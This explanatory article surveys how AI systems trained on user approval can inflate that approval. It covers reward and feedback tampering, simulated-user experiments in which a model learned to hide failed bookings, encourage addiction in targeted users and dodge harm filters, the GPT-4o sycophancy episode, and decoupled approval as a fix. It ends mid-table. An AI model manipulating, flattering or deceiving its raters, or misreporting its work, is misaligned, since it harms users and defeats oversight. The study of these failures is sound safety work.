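# Distinguishing Genuine Approval from Approval the AI System Caused

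## How a system can cause the approval it receives

Developers of AI systems often cannot write down in code what makes an answer, summary or recommendation good, but they can ask people. Someone rates an answer as good or bad, or picks the better of two, and the developers train the system to produce more of what people liked. A person's rating of an action or answer, when used for training, is called *approval*, and the person who gives it is the *judge*. Sometimes another AI model does the rating. "Judge" here includes what the person believes, prefers and feels when rating, since all of that affects the rating.

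Training an AI system on approval works as long as approval is good evidence of good behaviour. Approval becomes weaker evidence when the system's earlier actions have changed the person giving it. A user who has spent months with a flattering assistant may rate its next answer more highly than they otherwise would, and the extra points reflect the flattery rather than the quality of the answer. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, have proposed several ways to keep such approval out of training, or at least to estimate how much of it there is.

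### From ratings to behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called an agent learns from rewards. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its *policy*, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[Σ R(s, a, s′)], where s is the state, a is the action and s′ is the next state.

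When developers train an AI system on approval, the reward is the judge's rating or an estimate of it. They can train directly on ratings, such as a user's thumbs-up, or they can collect many ratings, fit a *reward model* that predicts how a person would rate an action, and train the system on the predictions. In both cases, the algorithm makes actions that led to high numbers more likely and other actions less likely, without information about why a number was high. If starting a reply with a compliment raises ratings more than careful reasoning does, compliments become more frequent, even if nobody planned it.

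A system judged by a person can change how it is judged, whereas no move a chess program makes can change what counts as checkmate. The person reads the system's output and changes in response, so in reinforcement learning terms the judge is part of the environment. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) applies this point to recommender systems. A reward-maximising recommender must model, at least implicitly, how users' preferences shift, and it may get more reward by moving users into a state in which they give higher ratings later.

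Clicks and watch time have the same problem as explicit ratings. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recommender that steers people into a long video series, which they keep watching because of the hours they have already put in. The more easily a system can influence people, the more likely it is to have an incentive to change them. "Incentive" here means only that the behaviour would raise the reward in training. A system may never act on an incentive, perhaps because training was too short for it to discover the behaviour. But *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) reported that manipulation and deception emerged, in rare cases, when researchers trained a language model to earn users' thumbs-up.

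### Three routes to undeserved approval

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. To produce the observed reward, something gathers information about what the agent did, someone or something evaluates it, and a computer records the result and passes it on. They use "tampering" to mean interfering with this process, as distinct from exploiting a loophole in a badly chosen reward function, which leaves the process intact.

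Suppose a coding assistant repairs software and its user rates each repair. The crudest way for the assistant to interfere is to alter the recorded rating. If it has access to the log, it can change the user's thumbs-down to a thumbs-up, so the result doesn't depend on the user's opinion. Everitt and colleagues use the term *reward function tampering* for inappropriate influence on the function that produces the reward. In one of their examples, a capable agent could set its own score in some versions of Super Mario by exploiting a bug that lets a particular sequence of moves run arbitrary code. In another, rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre could trigger "reward" directly by pressing a button, and they kept pressing it even when they needed food and sleep.

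The assistant could also hide what happened. For example, its repair might break another part of the program, and it might delete the test that would have revealed the damage before the user approves the repair. This time the log is accurate and the opinion is the user's own, but the user is mistaken about what the repair did. The paper's term for this is *RF-input tampering* (RF stands for reward function), which means inappropriate influence on the information the reward function has about the state of the world.

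Finally, the assistant could change how the user judges its work. Over several weeks, its remarks might persuade the user that tests are a waste of time, or its compliments might make the user more generous. The user then sees that the test was deleted, understands what that means, and approves anyway. Everitt and colleagues mention a possible real-world case, in which social media algorithms manipulate users' emotions to get more likes, but leave open whether this happens. The broader term *feedback tampering* covers any influence on the people or the process that supply the training signal.

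Asking the user again exposes a falsified log, and showing the user the missing facts exposes concealment. Neither check works once the system has changed the judge, because a fully informed user will sincerely give the same high rating again. The discussion from here on therefore focuses on changes to the judge.

Changing the person who judges is not sharply distinct from concealment, since hiding a failed test also changes a belief. A workable distinction is between beliefs about the particular event being judged and the standing beliefs, tastes and moods that a person brings to any event. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to say that someone's preferences have changed when they have merely learned a new fact. They also concede that existing methods of learning from ratings cannot separate preferences from cognitive biases, passing emotions and false beliefs. They suggest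 that a language model might win over its raters through flattery, an authoritative manner or hiding information, and these tactics fall on both sides of the distinction.

### Which path the approval took

The system causes all the approval it receives, so whether it caused the approval can't determine whether the approval is deserved. A person who approves of a correct answer does so because the system gave that answer, and a rating that did not depend on the output would be useless for training. The system also affects the judge, who has to read an answer before rating it and is changed by reading it, if only slightly.

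Whether approval is genuine depends on how the system's behaviour affected the rating. The judge may observe the behaviour and evaluate it by standards they would have held anyway, or the behaviour may change those standards or the judge's mood when applying them. One message can do both. For example, a reply that opens with a compliment and then answers the question gives the user something to assess and also makes the user more lenient, and training receives a single rating that combines both effects.

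Distinguishing genuine approval from approval the system caused requires a model that represents the judge separately from the thing judged. The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. Their model includes both the state of the world, s, and a *cognitive state*, θ, which comprises anything in the person that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs, and emotions. An action can change both, so the transition probabilities take the form T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). The model also replaces the single reward function with a family of them, R(s, a, s′; θ), one for each cognitive state the person could reach.

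In this model, the reward function for θ is whatever the best available technique for learning someone's evaluations would return if applied to the person in that state. It does not necessarily capture the person's deepest values. It would be surprising if the technique returned the same results for the same person at two moments eighty years apart.

Keeping a person's cognitive state, θ, separate from the rest of the world makes it easier to write down the question of how they would rate what is happening now if they were in a different state. One could instead treat the cognitive state as part of the world and make it an input to a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues reply that this either assumes an answer to the question of whose evaluation counts or leaves it open. On the most natural reading, such a function scores every action by the cognitive state the person is in at the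 time, which makes the current self the only authority. On any other reading, one still has to decide whose evaluation counts.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

The paper's simplest example is about a man called Bob, who has two possible cognitive states, natural and influenced. The world around him never changes. At each step, the AI system can either show him conspiracy content, which puts or keeps him in the influenced state, or do nothing, which returns him to the natural state. Bob rates being shown the content at −100 when he is in the natural state, but at +100 when he is in the influenced state and has become a conspiracy theorist.

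Natural Bob wants the system never to show him the material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob wants the system always to show it to him, even if he stops being one. So no policy is best by both sets of ratings.

Now suppose the system learns from Bob's rating at each step. The first showing loses 100 points, because Bob is still in his natural state when the system acts. Every later showing earns 100. If doing nothing is worth 0, the system breaks even after two steps and is ahead from the third. Carroll and colleagues accordingly find that, once training counts more than two steps of reward, the best policy is to show the content every time. A developer who looked only at the ratings would see one bad rating followed by only excellent ones, as if the system had started poorly and then learned what Bob likes.

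The initial score of −100 depends on the convention that the rating comes from Bob as he was when the system acted. But people usually rate things after seeing them. If Bob rated the content after it had changed him, even the first showing would score +100, and the record would contain no negative rating.

### Splitting a rating in two

The following split is a working device for the discussion ahead and does not come from Carroll and colleagues, though it uses their notation. Let θ be the judge's actual cognitive state, and let θ₀ be the state the judge would have been in at the same moment without the system's influence. The assumed course of events without that influence is the *baseline*. For any action a,

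R(a; θ) = R(a; θ₀) + [R(a; θ) − R(a; θ₀)].

The left-hand side is the approval the system receives. The first term on the right is *genuine approval*, the approval the judge would have given the same action if the system had not changed them. The bracket is *induced approval*, the part that exists only because the system's earlier actions changed the judge. For a showing to influenced Bob, the induced part is 100 − (−100) = 200. Three showings in a row give the following values.

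| Showing | Rating Bob gives | Rating by baseline Bob | Induced part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 | +100 | −100 | 200 |
| 3 | +100 | −100 | 200 |
| Total | +100 | −300 | 400 |

The approval a system causes can exceed the total approval it receives if users would otherwise have judged its work negatively. The system's effect on approval can also be negative. If it gradually loses its users' trust, they rate its later work lower, including work that deserved better.

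A system can induce approval without changing what the judge prefers. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person originally rates inaction at 5 and the influencing action at 0, but in the changed state rates them at 25 and 20. The person ranks inaction higher in both states, yet a system that learns from current ratings will take the influencing action at every step except the last, because the changed person rates everything 20 points higher. A lasting good mood would produce ratings like these. A check for changes in the judge's ranking would miss this induced approval.

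The subtraction assumes that a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other. Philosophers and economists dispute whether a person's evaluations can be compared across different selves, and Carroll and colleagues try to stay neutral. A reader who rejects such comparisons cannot rely on the figure of 200, but can still accept the reversal, in which baseline Bob would rather the system did nothing and influenced Bob would rather it showed him the content. The split also assumes an accurate record and two judges who have the same facts about the action, so it does not detect a falsified log or a deleted test.

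"Genuine" approval here means what this particular person would have said had the system left them alone. That person may be prejudiced, tired or wrong, and the system's influence may make them wiser, as a good course often does for a student. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone will gain access to a person's "true reward function", if there is such a thing, because that would take either a correct mathematical model of human bias or a person in an ideal state of knowledge and calm. Distinguishing genuine approval from caused approval doesn't require that access, but it does require a defensible choice of baseline, since people also change for reasons unrelated to the system.

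Training supplies Bob's actual rating at every step, but not the rating he would have given without the system's influence. By the second showing, he has already been influenced. Asking him how he would have rated it otherwise doesn't help, because he applies his new standards to the hypothetical as well. The rest of the discussion considers how to obtain that baseline rating, or how to train a system so that it gains nothing from the difference between the two ratings.

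## What happens when models are trained on their users' approval

Bob's reactions to conspiracy content are assumed, so his example shows only that a high-reward strategy exists, not whether ordinary training would find one. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training a real language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

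Companies have good reasons to want feedback from users: it is free, it tracks customer satisfaction, and it could let a chatbot adapt to each person. But users are easier to exploit than the paid raters developers usually hire. A model normally has no information about which paid rater will score its answer, so training can only teach it tricks that work on raters in general. Users, however, rate a system they have been talking to, and it may have notes on them from earlier conversations.

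### Four settings with simulated users

Williams and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to a second copy of Llama-3 playing the user. That copy also rated each reply from 1 to 10, except in one setting, where OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did the rating. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They then trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs examples of good and bad replies but no side-by-side comparisons. They repeated the cycle with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

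The conversations began from about 128,000 different openings across four settings. At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning harmful behaviour could get a good rating from them.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do | How this earned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to drink, gamble, steal or lash out, and hopes for support | Encourage it and leave out the dangers | Told users what they already wanted to hear |
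| Booking help | Wants a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim success, ignore the failure, or talk the user out of booking | Concealed the failure or changed what the user wanted |
| Advice on actions | Is unsure whether to try something risky | Play down the drawbacks so that the user goes ahead | Changed how the user felt when rating the next reply |
| Political questions | Reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion | Told users what they already wanted to hear |

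Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme with further training. Before training, the model rarely behaved harmfully, although it already tended to agree with people about politics and sometimes gave bad advice on risky actions. The training method has no special means of searching for new behaviour, so it must have built on small random differences between replies. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards wrote that she was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for more. The trained model praised the plan and assured her it wasn't stealing. Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which is more than three times the size of the Llama model, developed similar behaviour.

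None of the three routes to undeserved approval was involved in the therapy talk and political questions. The record was accurate, the users saw the whole reply, and they wanted support or agreement before the conversation began. Almost all of their approval is therefore genuine by the working definition, but the pharmacist's case shows that genuine approval guarantees little. A method that removed all induced approval from training would not change the model's behaviour in these conversations.

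Williams and colleagues make the same distinction in their terminology. They call what they observed "feedback gaming" and think "tampering" better describes cases where a system changes users more deeply and lastingly, such as by altering their preferences or values.

When helping with bookings, the model mostly learned to conceal failures. Users tended to give a low rating when it admitted that a booking had failed, and they couldn't see the failed attempt. So the model learned to announce a successful booking, or to keep asking for details as though it had not yet tried. It also learned to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This hides the failure too, but it works by changing a preference, since a user who no longer wants the trip has no reason to give the model a low rating for failing to book it. The change concerns one trip and may not outlast the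 conversation, but the model has still changed what the person rating it wants.

### When advice changes the next rating

In the setting closest to induced approval, users ask whether to do something risky. One user, stressed by work, asks whether online bingo would be a safe way to relax. The model replies, and a second model estimates how likely the user now is to go ahead. Whether the user does is then chosen at random using that estimate. Users who go ahead have a good time. The conversation resumes, the model replies again, and the user rates that reply as well. Training uses the average of the ratings, so a high rating for the second reply also rewards the first.

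Call the two replies a₁ and a₂, and let p(a₁) be the probability that the user goes ahead after reading the first. The user's cognitive state is then either θ_yes or θ_no, depending on what they did, and the expected rating of the second reply is

p(a₁) · R(a₂; θ_yes) + (1 − p(a₁)) · R(a₂; θ_no).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user would give the second reply an 8 after an enjoyable evening of bingo and a 6 otherwise. If 30% of users would have played without advice and 80% play after encouragement, the encouragement raises the expected rating from 6.6 to 7.6. The extra point is induced approval, because the second reply itself is no better. It equals the change in the probability of playing multiplied by the difference between the two ratings: (0.8 − 0.3) × (8 − 6) = 1.

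During training, the model learned to use this opportunity by leaving out the negative consequences of the risky action, and a much larger share of users went ahead with it.

The result is harder to interpret than the formula suggests, because a user who enjoyed the evening may also be giving the model credit for its advice. The second rating would then partly be delayed feedback on the first reply, which developers would want even if it came too early to reflect later harm from gambling. The simulation doesn't separate this credit from a good mood that makes the user rate everything more highly. The researchers also assumed that risky actions turn out pleasantly, which they describe as unrealistic. So the experiment shows that training will use a path from advice to behaviour to ratings where one exists, but it doesn't show how often one exists with real users.

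It also does not show a slow change in a person, since these conversations lasted only two turns. Williams and colleagues tried training on conversations of up to ten steps, but the training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harmful behaviour. They attribute this to their method working poorly over longer conversations, and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

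### Targeting a small minority

One objection is that most people would not approve of a chatbot encouraging an addiction. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which most users rated harmful encouragement badly and only some, the gameable users, rated it well. The model received background notes that described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

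Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The reward favours this because only a model that treats the two groups differently can get high ratings from both.

The model could also learn to target users by a cue unrelated to gullibility. In one variation, the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the model learned to exploit users who liked red. It learned this faster than it had learned to exploit users described as gullible, possibly because that description made a safety-trained model more careful. In another variation, the conversations opened identically, and the model had to work out along the way which kind of user it was talking to. It made many mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the rest.

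This is also the researchers' main answer to doubts about their simulated users. The result requires only that a few people rate like the pharmacist and that something in the conversation shows who they are. The behaviour is also hard to find, because a developer who reads a random sample of conversations will see good advice in nearly all of them.

Asking the model for its reasons did not help much either. When the researchers gave one of the trained models a private space to reason before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being good for the user. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply.

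### Safety data, filters and benchmarks

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the behaviour. The first was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in therapy conversations fell only slightly.

The second approach was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. An outsider should easily recognise that a conversation encouraging theft is a bad example, even if the user gave it a thumbs-up. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point harm score with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every setting, and the benefits did not add up when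 versions were combined.

When the model helped with bookings, the filter stopped it from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, which was the most obvious way to conceal a failure. Training then favoured steering users away from booking, a tactic that worked by changing what they wanted. The filtering model had access to the failed booking attempts, and its instructions specifically described hiding errors from the user as deception, but it still let these conversations through. Each message on its own can pass for a sensible question about the weather or the cost.

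Filtering failed for a different reason in therapy talk and political questions. The filter removed most of the problematic conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

Standard tests gave little warning of the problem. The researchers tested for toxic language and ran two tests of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter its users. One sycophancy test measures whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests another, and the other measures whether it praises a poem or argument more when the user likes it. Scores often did not change, even for models trained entirely on gameable users, and the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original. Adding safety data to the training improved the scores, but models did not behave much better in therapy conversations,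 so a developer who relied on the scores would have thought the problem was solved.

A model that judges conversations can detect the more blatant behaviour, but only if it is given conversations like those used in training. The developer has these conversations, but an outside tester usually doesn't.

The experiments were all simulated, and some details are artificial, such as a booking tool that always fails. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible conditions, not to estimate how often it does. Repeating the experiment with real people would mean exposing them to increasingly harmful chatbots, which would be expensive and ethically questionable. The researchers instead cite a user study by Jiaxin Wen and others, which found similar effects with real annotators in lower-stakes tasks.

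### How people rate real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values. Claude models classified the conversations, and over 95% of their ratings fell within one severity level of a human's.

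Severe cases were rare in a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe cases of some kind. When users' beliefs were at risk, it was most often because Claude validated what they already suspected. Users typically built on the validation and asked for more, and most of these conversations escalated.

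The researchers analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. When the transcript contained signs that the harm had happened, the ratings depended on the type of harm. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average. Users who had acted against their values, or taken on value judgements that were not their own, gave far fewer. Many of these users expressed regret, some of them immediately after sending a message that Claude wrote for them.

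If the system had changed its users' judgment, users who had adopted a false belief would be expected to rate the conversation highly. But people who were already convinced would give the same ratings if they simply enjoyed being agreed with. Sharma and colleagues had one rating for each conversation, so they could not know how the same user would have rated a more sceptical reply. They also could not follow a user from one conversation to the next. The share of problematic conversations in the rated data rose during 2025, but they could not tell whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or different people had started giving ratings. The study does establish that validation and high ratings go together in real use.

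Developers rarely train on raw thumbs-up alone, so the researchers also tested a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and collected 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used best-of-N sampling, in which the preference model scores N replies and the highest-scoring one is selected. A larger N optimises harder for the preference model's score, so the share of disempowering replies among those selected should grow with N if the model favours them and shrink if it penalises them.

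The preference model did not substantially favor such replies, as users apparently did, or correct for that preference. The prompts were artificial, and the model that classified the replies sometimes treated near-identical ones differently, so a modest effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

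OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

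Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new model looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions, and people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, and it released the model based on the user data. The rollout finished on 25 April, and the company began to reverse it on 28 April.

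User approval was therefore both a training signal and a test of the result. A model that has learned to please users will do well in a test of whether users are pleased, so the A/B test could not reveal this fault. The testers' doubts were better evidence because the testers were looking for something other than their own satisfaction.

Like the therapy talk example, the GPT-4o episode mainly shows a model flattering people who already liked flattery. OpenAI's account contains no evidence that the model changed how users rated later answers. But OpenAI acknowledged in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

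### Whether flattery changes the judge

Controlled experiments can better isolate induced approval, because random assignment creates two groups that differ only in the AI they used. The ideal experiment would expose one group to a flattering assistant and the other to a neutral one, then ask both to rate the same new answer. Any difference in their ratings would be induced approval. The available studies mostly ask people to rate the assistant they have just used, so the ratings reflect both the quality of its replies and any change in the person.

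*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. Both compared a sycophantic AI, which took the user's side, with one that did not. In one experiment, people read an AI's reply to a hypothetical dispute. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds.

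In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% higher on average. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. After the live conversation, they rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published a version in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and again found that a single interaction reduced people's willingness to take responsibility.

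One conversation can therefore change a belief and raise a rating. The two effects may be connected, since someone newly convinced that they were right will probably think better of the AI that agreed with them. But the belief concerns the conflict under discussion, and the rating came immediately afterwards. The increase in trust is more suggestive because it could carry over to later answers, though the experiments did not measure whether it did.

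More flattery does not always earn more approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compares four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy first, one told to flatter mildly, one told to flatter strongly, and one given only the default instructions. In a test where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6%, and the strongly flattering version 8.7%. When 200 people each discussed topics such as the four-day week with one of the four versions, they rated the accuracy-first version lowest for respect and satisfaction, but rated the flattering versions no higher than the default.

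This fits with Cheng and colleagues' results, because their sycophantic AI took the user's side about as often as ordinary commercial models did. Models seem to lose approval when they are less agreeable than the default. The result is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's experience, in which users seemed to like a model that was more sycophantic than its predecessor. This may be because Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people per version and could easily have missed a small advantage that training on millions of ratings would pick up. Their instructions also changed the model's tone as well as how much it agreed, so participants may have disliked the manner of the accuracy-first version rather than its independence. People changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions, which gives little sign that flattery changed the people judging the AI in these short discussions.

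*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of change over time. Over three weeks, its 1,364 participants either discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI in 12 sessions or, in the control group, used no AI. The AI kept no memory between sessions and did not change during the study, so any trend in the ratings had to come from the participants or the topics they chose.

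People who used the sycophantic AI felt more understood by it as the weeks went on, and this feeling grew faster than in the neutral group. This looks like a change in the people judging the AI, but a limited one. The neutral group also felt increasingly understood, so repeated use had some effect without flattery, and no other session rating rose. The sycophantic AI was rated more helpful from the start, but that advantage did not grow. A developer training on helpfulness ratings would have found little sign of growing induced approval over the three weeks.

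Another result comes closer to the ideal experiment because both groups rated something other than their AI. Participants who had used the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their ordinary social lives than those who had used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues link the difference to how close the AI came to making participants feel as understood as their friends and family did. The effect is small and the measure was exploratory, but the result suggests that flattery had changed the standard by which people judged company in general.

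In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, and they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. These people had only just started using the AI, so their choice reflects tastes they already had.

Longer exposure can also push different measures of approval in opposite directions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran trials with 3,534 people, adjusting a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less and less, but grew more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship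 in future. Their beliefs about whether AI is conscious also shifted. The people judging the models had changed in ways that lasted beyond a single conversation, and the effect on training would depend on what the developer measured. Enjoyment ratings would fall over the month, while a measure of how much people wanted to come back would rise.

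## Decoupled approval: rating actions other than the one taken

An action can raise its own score when the judge rates it after it has had its effect. For example, if an assistant's flattery puts its user in a generous mood, the flattering reply benefits first because the user rates it after reading it. Several researchers have therefore proposed having the judge rate either the action before it happens or a different action.

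### Approval-directed agents

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014. Such an agent predicts how highly its overseer, the person whose approval counts, would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. In *Abstract approval-direction* (2015), Christiano wrote the rule as choosing the action a that maximises V(a), the extent to which the human operator would, on reflection, consider a to be a good action.

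If a developer instead builds an agent to bring about an outcome, such as a satisfied user, the agent can succeed by making the user easier to satisfy. An approval-directed agent would do this only if the overseer would approve of it after thinking it over, and few people would approve of a plan to lower their standards. However, an approval-directed agent cannot use good plans whose merits the overseer fails to see. In chess, it would play the moves that look best to the overseer, even if it could work out that other moves were stronger. Christiano hoped to reduce this limitation by giving overseers AI assistants and improving the assistants and the agents together.

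Christiano's early proposal already let the overseer rate any action at any time, including actions the agent never took. In a later version, the agent usually acts without review, but occasionally it submits a description of its chosen action to a person for a score. Training uses only these scores.

### Rating a proposal before it happens

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, turned this idea into training algorithms that they could analyse mathematically and test. They introduce it with a simple protocol in which the agent describes a proposed action, a human supervisor scores the proposal, and the agent acts only after that. The supervisor could also block proposals that score badly.

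The coding assistant might plan to persuade its user that tests are a waste of time. Under this protocol, the user scores that plan while they still believe in tests, so the persuasion cannot improve the plan's score. It can still improve later scores. If the user carelessly allows the plan on Monday, they will score Tuesday's proposals by their new standards.

The protocol also assumes that describing an action affects the supervisor less than carrying it out. This is reasonable for a robot that moves boxes but less so for a chatbot, whose actions are text, because the supervisor has to read a flattering reply to score it.

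Uesato and colleagues call the protocol impractical for another reason: a person would have to respond before every step the agent takes.

### Two draws from the same policy

*Decoupled approval* removes the wait. At each step, the algorithm draws two actions independently from the agent's current policy. The agent carries out the first, a, and the supervisor rates the second, k, as something the agent might have done in the same situation. The second action is called the *query*, and training uses only its rating.

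Action a may well be influencing the supervisor when they rate k. But because the algorithm drew k independently of a, k is no more likely to be manipulative than if a had been harmless. The supervisor can also rate queries while the agent keeps working.

The term "decoupled" comes from 2017 work by Tom Everitt and others, in which an agent learned from feedback about situations other than its current one. Uesato and colleagues keep the current situation and change only the action, so the supervisor's effort goes into situations the agent actually meets. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats decoupled approval as a special case of a wider scheme.

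One version of the algorithm uses *policy gradients*, a standard method that adjusts a policy directly. After each rating, it updates the policy's parameters, w:

w ← w + α · d · ∇ log π(k | s)

Here d is the rating received, α sets the size of the adjustment, and π(k | s) is the probability that the policy chooses k in state s. The last factor, ∇ log π(k | s), is the direction to move the parameters to make k more likely. A higher rating therefore moves the policy further towards k. If k is always the action the agent took, the rule becomes ordinary policy-gradient training on approval, which is *coupled*.

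The method comes with a proof, which depends on an assumption about how tampering affects ratings. Let δ(s, k) be the supervisor's rating of k without tampering, and let s′ be the state after the agent has carried out a. Uesato and colleagues assume that tampering is *additive and query-independent*:

d = δ(s, k) + c(s′)

The tampering term c(s′) can be arbitrarily large and can depend on what the agent has done, but it must be the same whichever query the supervisor is rating.

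Under this assumption, the average update has two parts:

E[d · ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The first part is the update that untampered ratings would produce. The second part is a product of two averages, which is valid because c(s′) depends on a, and the algorithm drew a and k independently. Its last factor is zero:

E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) · ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

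The sums run over all the actions the policy could choose. The probabilities of these actions always add up to 1, so raising every action's rating by the same amount doesn't make any of them more likely on average. The tampering term therefore vanishes from the average update.

In coupled training, a and k are the same action, so the product no longer splits into two averages. An action that produces a large c(s′) receives that bonus in its own rating, so training makes the action more likely.

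The cancellation holds only on average, so tampering still makes individual updates noisier. It can also fail if the two draws become correlated during training. Uesato and colleagues found this in a toy problem with Q-learning, another standard method, which keeps a running estimate of each action's rating. In their problem, the desired action deserves a 1, the corrupting action deserves a 0, and taking the corrupting action adds 10 to the next rating.

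The policy changes during training, and when the agent often takes the corrupting action, the algorithm also often queries it. The corrupting action therefore collects more than its share of inflated ratings, even though the action taken and the action queried are drawn independently at each step. To correct for this, the researchers gave more weight to updates for actions that the algorithm rarely queries. They ran each method 100 times from random starting estimates and counted the runs in which the desired action was ahead more than 80% of the time. This happened in 98% of runs with the correction, 15% without it, and none with ordinary coupled Q-learning.

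They also tried the policy-gradient version on 1,000 small, randomly generated problems with large opportunities for tampering. Decoupled training reached more than 80% of the approver's own score in all of the problems, while coupled training did so in only 35% of them.

### Flattery under coupled and decoupled training

Suppose a user would rate an honest answer 2 and a flattering answer 1, but receiving a flattering answer puts them in a good mood, which adds 10 to the next rating they give.

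In coupled training, the user rates the answer they have just received. Honest answers earn 2 and flattering answers earn 1 + 10 = 11, so training favours flattery.

In decoupled training, the user receives one answer and rates another. If the assistant flatters half the time, the user is in a good mood for half the ratings of each kind of answer, which raises the average for both kinds by 5. Honest answers then average 7 and flattering ones 6, so training favors honest answers. Flattery still inflates the ratings, but it no longer changes which kind of answer is rated higher.

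Now suppose flattery gives the user a taste for flattery instead of a good mood, so the extra 10 points go only to flattering answers. At the same 50% rate, honest answers get an average rating of 2 and flattering ones get 6. If p is the probability that the assistant flatters, the average ratings are as follows:

| Effect of flattery on the user | Training | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
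|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 to any rating | Coupled | 2 | 11 | Flattery |
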